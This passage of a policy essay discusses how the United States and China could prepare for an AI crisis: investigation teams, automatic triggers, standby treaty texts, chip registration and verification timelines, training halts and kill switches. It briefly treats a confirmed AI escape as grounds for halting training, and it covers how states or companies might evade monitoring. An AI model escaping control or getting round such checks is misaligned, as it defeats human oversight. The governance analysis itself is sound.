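Wilkinson and colleagues propose a less demanding stopgap, in which outsiders use AI systems' public interfaces to monitor their behavior, much as financial regulators watch markets before they inspect a firm's internal practices. Such monitoring could work for released products, but it would miss the unreleased systems that would do much of the research in an intelligence explosion.

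To establish a cause quickly, states need investigators whom both sides believe. Several governments have created AI safety and security institutes, and Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving them a formal role in crises and the money to perform it. Some already have agreements to test companies' models. Together, the institutes could send rapid-response teams across borders, as WHO sends medical experts during outbreaks. The teams would start among countries that already share intelligence, because those countries trust one another.

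Beijing would have little reason to accept a finding by America's allies that a Chinese system was at fault. After Chernobyl, Soviet specialists could give their account at an agency their own country belonged to. Washington and Beijing could get part of that benefit by agreeing now on the evidence a company must preserve after an incident, such as prompts, the system's recorded reasoning and its training history. Both sides could then examine the same records without having to trust each other's investigators.

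### Triggers

States could avoid some of the kind of delay that came before the pandemic treaty talks by agreeing in advance which events or measurements will trigger which responses.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "red lines", which are levels or types of AI risk that states agree not to accept. Crossing one would activate a protocol, such as threat reporting when someone uses AI to design a biological weapon. Governments would also write emergency powers into domestic law that take effect automatically under defined conditions. Officials could then quickly demand data from a company, temporarily restrict its operations and open international channels, subject to court review.

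Bank regulators already use automatic triggers. Since the 2008 crisis, they have scored the world's most important banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold must hold extra capital and accept closer supervision. This works because regulators can measure a bank's size and its links to other banks. AI has no equally settled measure of danger, though the research indicators that Chan and colleagues want companies to report could form part of one.

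A trigger based on such indicators could start a response before anyone was harmed. Chan and colleagues suggest several measures that governments could have ready:

- limiting how far capabilities may increase in a given period
- requiring adequate safety measures, such as close monitoring, before a company continues automated research
- keeping some systems on networks cut off from the internet
- pausing specific research workloads in a data centre.

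They leave open how much evidence should activate each measure, which may be the hardest part for governments to agree on. A mild measure can be activated by weaker evidence because a false alarm would do little harm. For example, the two governments could be obliged to meet within days if the share of research done by AI at one company suddenly jumped. A halt to training would need stronger evidence, such as a confirmed escape.

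### Standby texts

A standby text is an agreement that states or experts draft before a crisis so that governments can adopt it quickly after one. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that negotiators should settle its main obligations, vocabulary and general approach to enforcement in advance. The rest should be modules that states can choose and adjust, because a failure in financial markets would need different rules from an AI-enabled biological attack. Existing bodies would enforce the rules where possible. For example, the Financial Stability Board could extend its arrangements for crisis coordination to a financial shock caused by AI, without a new treaty.

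The main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases used in cooling, to the Montreal Protocol. The United States led the drafting of a full text, which was ready years before enough governments supported it. Governments can evidently save drafting time by preparing a text before it has political support, but in this case the support did not come from a sudden shock.

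A closer parallel is the European Union's directive on giving immediate protection to large numbers of refugees, adopted in 2001 after the wars in the former Yugoslavia. Governments left it unused for two decades, even when more than a million people arrived in 2015. They activated it eight days after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Having the law in place made it possible to act that quickly, but it was also in place in 2015, so it does not explain why governments chose to act in 2022.

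Scher and colleagues have drafted an AI agreement modelled partly on nuclear treaties. Its main limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed only with advance approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| More than 10^23, to modify a model that already exists | Banned |

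Before a run that needed approval, the government concerned would submit the code, the data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the run used only methods on an agreed list, and both would have to approve it in writing. An international technical body could pause a run that showed worrying capabilities or behaviour.

The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Without this power, a limit could become obsolete before states amended it.

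To enforce the draft's restrictions on AI research, governments would monitor people with the relevant skills through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have these skills. Monitoring them would become much less useful once AI systems could do the research.

The draft agreement is far from ready to sign. Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as guesses and leave important definitions and monitoring methods to annexes that negotiators would still have to write. The WHO's members have spent more than a year on a single annex. The draft also comes from researchers at a campaigning institute, whereas Soviet and Western experts helped write the IAEA's guidelines. Because governments do not yet support the full agreement, its drafters propose reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building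 measures.

An adopted text also has to take effect quickly. The 1996 ban on all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and several have not, including the United States and China. An AI treaty could take effect as soon as the United States and China had consented, with other states joining later.

Governments could also apply parts of a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. The United States and Russia did this with some provisions of New START, a nuclear arms treaty, when they signed it in April 2010, ten months before it entered into force. Before a crisis, American and Chinese lawyers could work out which duties each government can accept without its legislature's approval.

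### Why verification would take longest

Inspection takes longer than changing a text, which diplomats can do overnight, because inspectors have to find the chips and work out what they are being used for. The table combines estimates by Scher and colleagues with those they cite from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

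| Task | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Locate large data centres | Days or weeks | Scher and colleagues |
| Register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site | 120 days from entry into force (a deadline, not a forecast) | Scher and colleagues |
| Develop basic monitoring built into chips | Months | Aarne and colleagues |
| Develop built-in monitoring that could withstand covert cheating by a state | 2–5 years | Aarne and colleagues |
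| Then add it to existing chips | 1–2 years, if governments already track the chips | Scher and colleagues |
| Or replace them with new chips | About 4 years | Aarne and colleagues |

Secure monitoring built into existing chips would take about three to seven years. Until then, inspectors would need continuing physical access to data centres.

The 16-chip limit follows from the limits on training. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so using one to break the ban would be impractical. But smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

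Delay makes the search harder because inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year and below two after two years to give the same protection.

Inspectors can be trained in months. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, and their inspectors began work less than seven months later, with the United States setting up its inspection agency in that time. But those inspectors mainly checked missiles, launchers and buildings. An AI inspector also has to determine what a chip is computing, without exposing the model weights and trade secrets stored on it.

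If states adopted a binding AI text on day 17, as quickly as Resolution 1373, they would finish registering and moving their chips on day 137 under the draft's timetable. If the text instead entered into force on day 184, like the notification convention, they would finish on day 304. Neither date allows for a reliable way to check what every chip is doing.

A register of large computing clusters compiled before the crisis could save much of those 120 days. Governments could start without a treaty by requiring their own companies to report these clusters and checking the reports against sales records and electricity use. They could exchange their registers later.

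Scher and colleagues also suggest dealing with the largest sites first. States would declare and secure sites with more than 100,000 H100s within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days. The biggest sites would be under supervision by day 40, although a state that wanted to cheat would have more time to hide its smaller sites.

### A temporary halt

If verification takes months to set up, states could stop the riskiest work in the meantime. From November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a test ban. The halt relied on parallel promises rather than a treaty and lasted almost three years. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a large series of tests, which it must have prepared during the pause.

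In November 2013 Iran agreed with six powers to freeze the most sensitive parts of its nuclear programme for six months in return for limited relief from sanctions. The freeze began 57 days later, and the parties extended it until they reached a full agreement in July 2015. The IAEA could check the freeze from the start because its inspectors already worked in Iran.

An AI company can stop its own training almost at once, as OpenAI did in September 2026. Making every rival stop is harder, and it is unclear which law an American president could use to do so. On 11 September 2001 aviation officials had the authority to ground civilian flights, and some 4,500 aircraft landed within about three hours. President Harry Truman lacked such authority when he seized the country's steel mills in 1952, but the government held them for 55 days before the Supreme Court ruled against him. A legally doubtful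 order might last long enough for a short halt, but a judge could block it within days. Congress could give the president clear authority in advance to suspend training for a limited period.

China's government faces fewer legal obstacles. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin.

The Security Council could extend a halt to other countries under Article 40 of the UN Charter, which provides for temporary measures that do not prejudge anyone's claims. Such measures can be slow to work. The Council invoked the article in July 1987 when it demanded a ceasefire between Iran and Iraq, but Iran did not accept until a year later.

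Each side would then have to check the other. If both switched off their largest data centres completely, satellites could detect the drop in heat and inspectors could confirm that the chips had no power. But companies use many of the same chips to serve customers, so a complete shutdown would be very expensive.

A halt that banned only training would cost less, but inspectors would have to distinguish training from ordinary use. It would also leave a large gap, because existing models could still be used for AI research. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can automate much of AI development, controls would have to cover the use of models too, and would be more invasive. A halt is therefore easiest to check before AI can do most of the research.

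Wilkinson and colleagues ask developers to build "kill switches" into their systems. These would help a company that wanted to stop, but a rival would still need proof that the company had used them.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a stronger arrangement from earlier proposals, in which states hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure. Any of them could stop work on that infrastructure by withholding its key. A halt could then be almost immediate, but states would have to install the system beforehand and give a rival the power to switch off a major industry. The rest of Finke's paper assumes that states have not installed such a system.

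A halt of fixed length would probably be easier to accept than an open-ended one. If both sides complied, the United States would keep most of its lead over China, which Finke puts at about seven months. But a 90-day halt would end before the draft's 120-day deadline for registering chips. States would have to start the register before the crisis or be ready to renew the halt.

### Could AI speed up the negotiations?

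Chan and colleagues suggest that governments find safe ways to use AI in policymaking so that institutions can respond faster. In a negotiation, AI could translate drafts, compare them with existing treaties and look for wording that meets several governments' stated demands, which would probably help small delegations most.

Faster drafting would have saved little time after Chernobyl. Experts spent 26 of the 153 days on the texts. Even if AI had cut that to one day, states would have adopted the conventions no earlier than about day 128. In the pandemic talks, governments understood one another's demands well but still refused to accept them.

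Computers may help more with disputes about facts. In the late 1970s, delegates negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea used a model of seabed mining, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to test what companies could afford to pay. It helped them agree on financial terms, but the full negotiations still took nine years. A model that both sides accepted could similarly show how much a limit on AI training would cost each country.

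Getting both sides to accept a shared AI system for negotiations would be difficult, because neither the United States nor China would readily enter its negotiating position into a system run by the other's companies. If each used its own, the systems could produce objections as quickly as compromises. China would still have to decide whether to admit inspectors, and the United States whether to give up part of its lead.

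### Haste, false alarms and refusal

Rules that states write in a few weeks may be badly designed and hard to remove. Resolution 1373 still has no end date. In a survey of comparable agreements, Finke found that none of the arms control and environmental treaties sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly cover withdrawal by a single state.

Finke recommends limiting AI training for five years while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the limits. The conditions for relaxing them would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If states could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. A state could also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Bearce and colleagues' findings suggest that an expiry date might also speed up the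 talks.

Finke accepts that a deadline has drawbacks. Companies that expected the limits to lapse could prepare to expand rapidly, and lobbyists would know exactly when to press governments. Scher and colleagues would instead keep the limits until researchers had shown how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

The four-month notice period is also debatable. Finke chose it because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so a member could leave in time to stay ahead of an outside state that had just started building one. But if AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, those four months would bring more than three years' worth of progress at today's pace.

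Triggers can also go wrong. A company might keep its reported figures just below a threshold, or a hostile group might stage an incident to set off a response. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse badly drafted powers to slow down every company except one it favours. These risks are good reasons to make automatic measures short and require a fresh decision to continue them, as the 30-day rule in the draft agreement does. The case for having no triggers is weaker, because officials who have to decide everything during a crisis can also be wrong and are likely to be slower.

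Governments may also ignore their own plans. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, and both then suffered high death rates from COVID-19. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that whether governments used a prepared text would still depend on political will at the time. They recommend crisis exercises, as do Chan and colleagues, which would at least familiarize officials with a plan before they needed it. But officials also have to act on what they learn. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016 but had carried out only some of the resulting recommendations when COVID-19 arrived.

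States may refuse even to draft rules before a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that governments can discuss a text without committing to it. They could agree on its general shape and leave the hardest questions about enforcement, costs and sovereignty until the approval stage. That would make drafting easier, but it would postpone the kind of dispute that has most delayed the pandemic treaty. A standby text that left inspections unresolved would save little time on an AI agreement.

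A government can make some preparations without a foreign partner. It can register its own chips, require its companies to report incidents and preserve records, test monitoring equipment in its own data centres, and specify in law who may order a halt. The United States and China could each do this without trusting the other, which would leave them less to build together after a shock.
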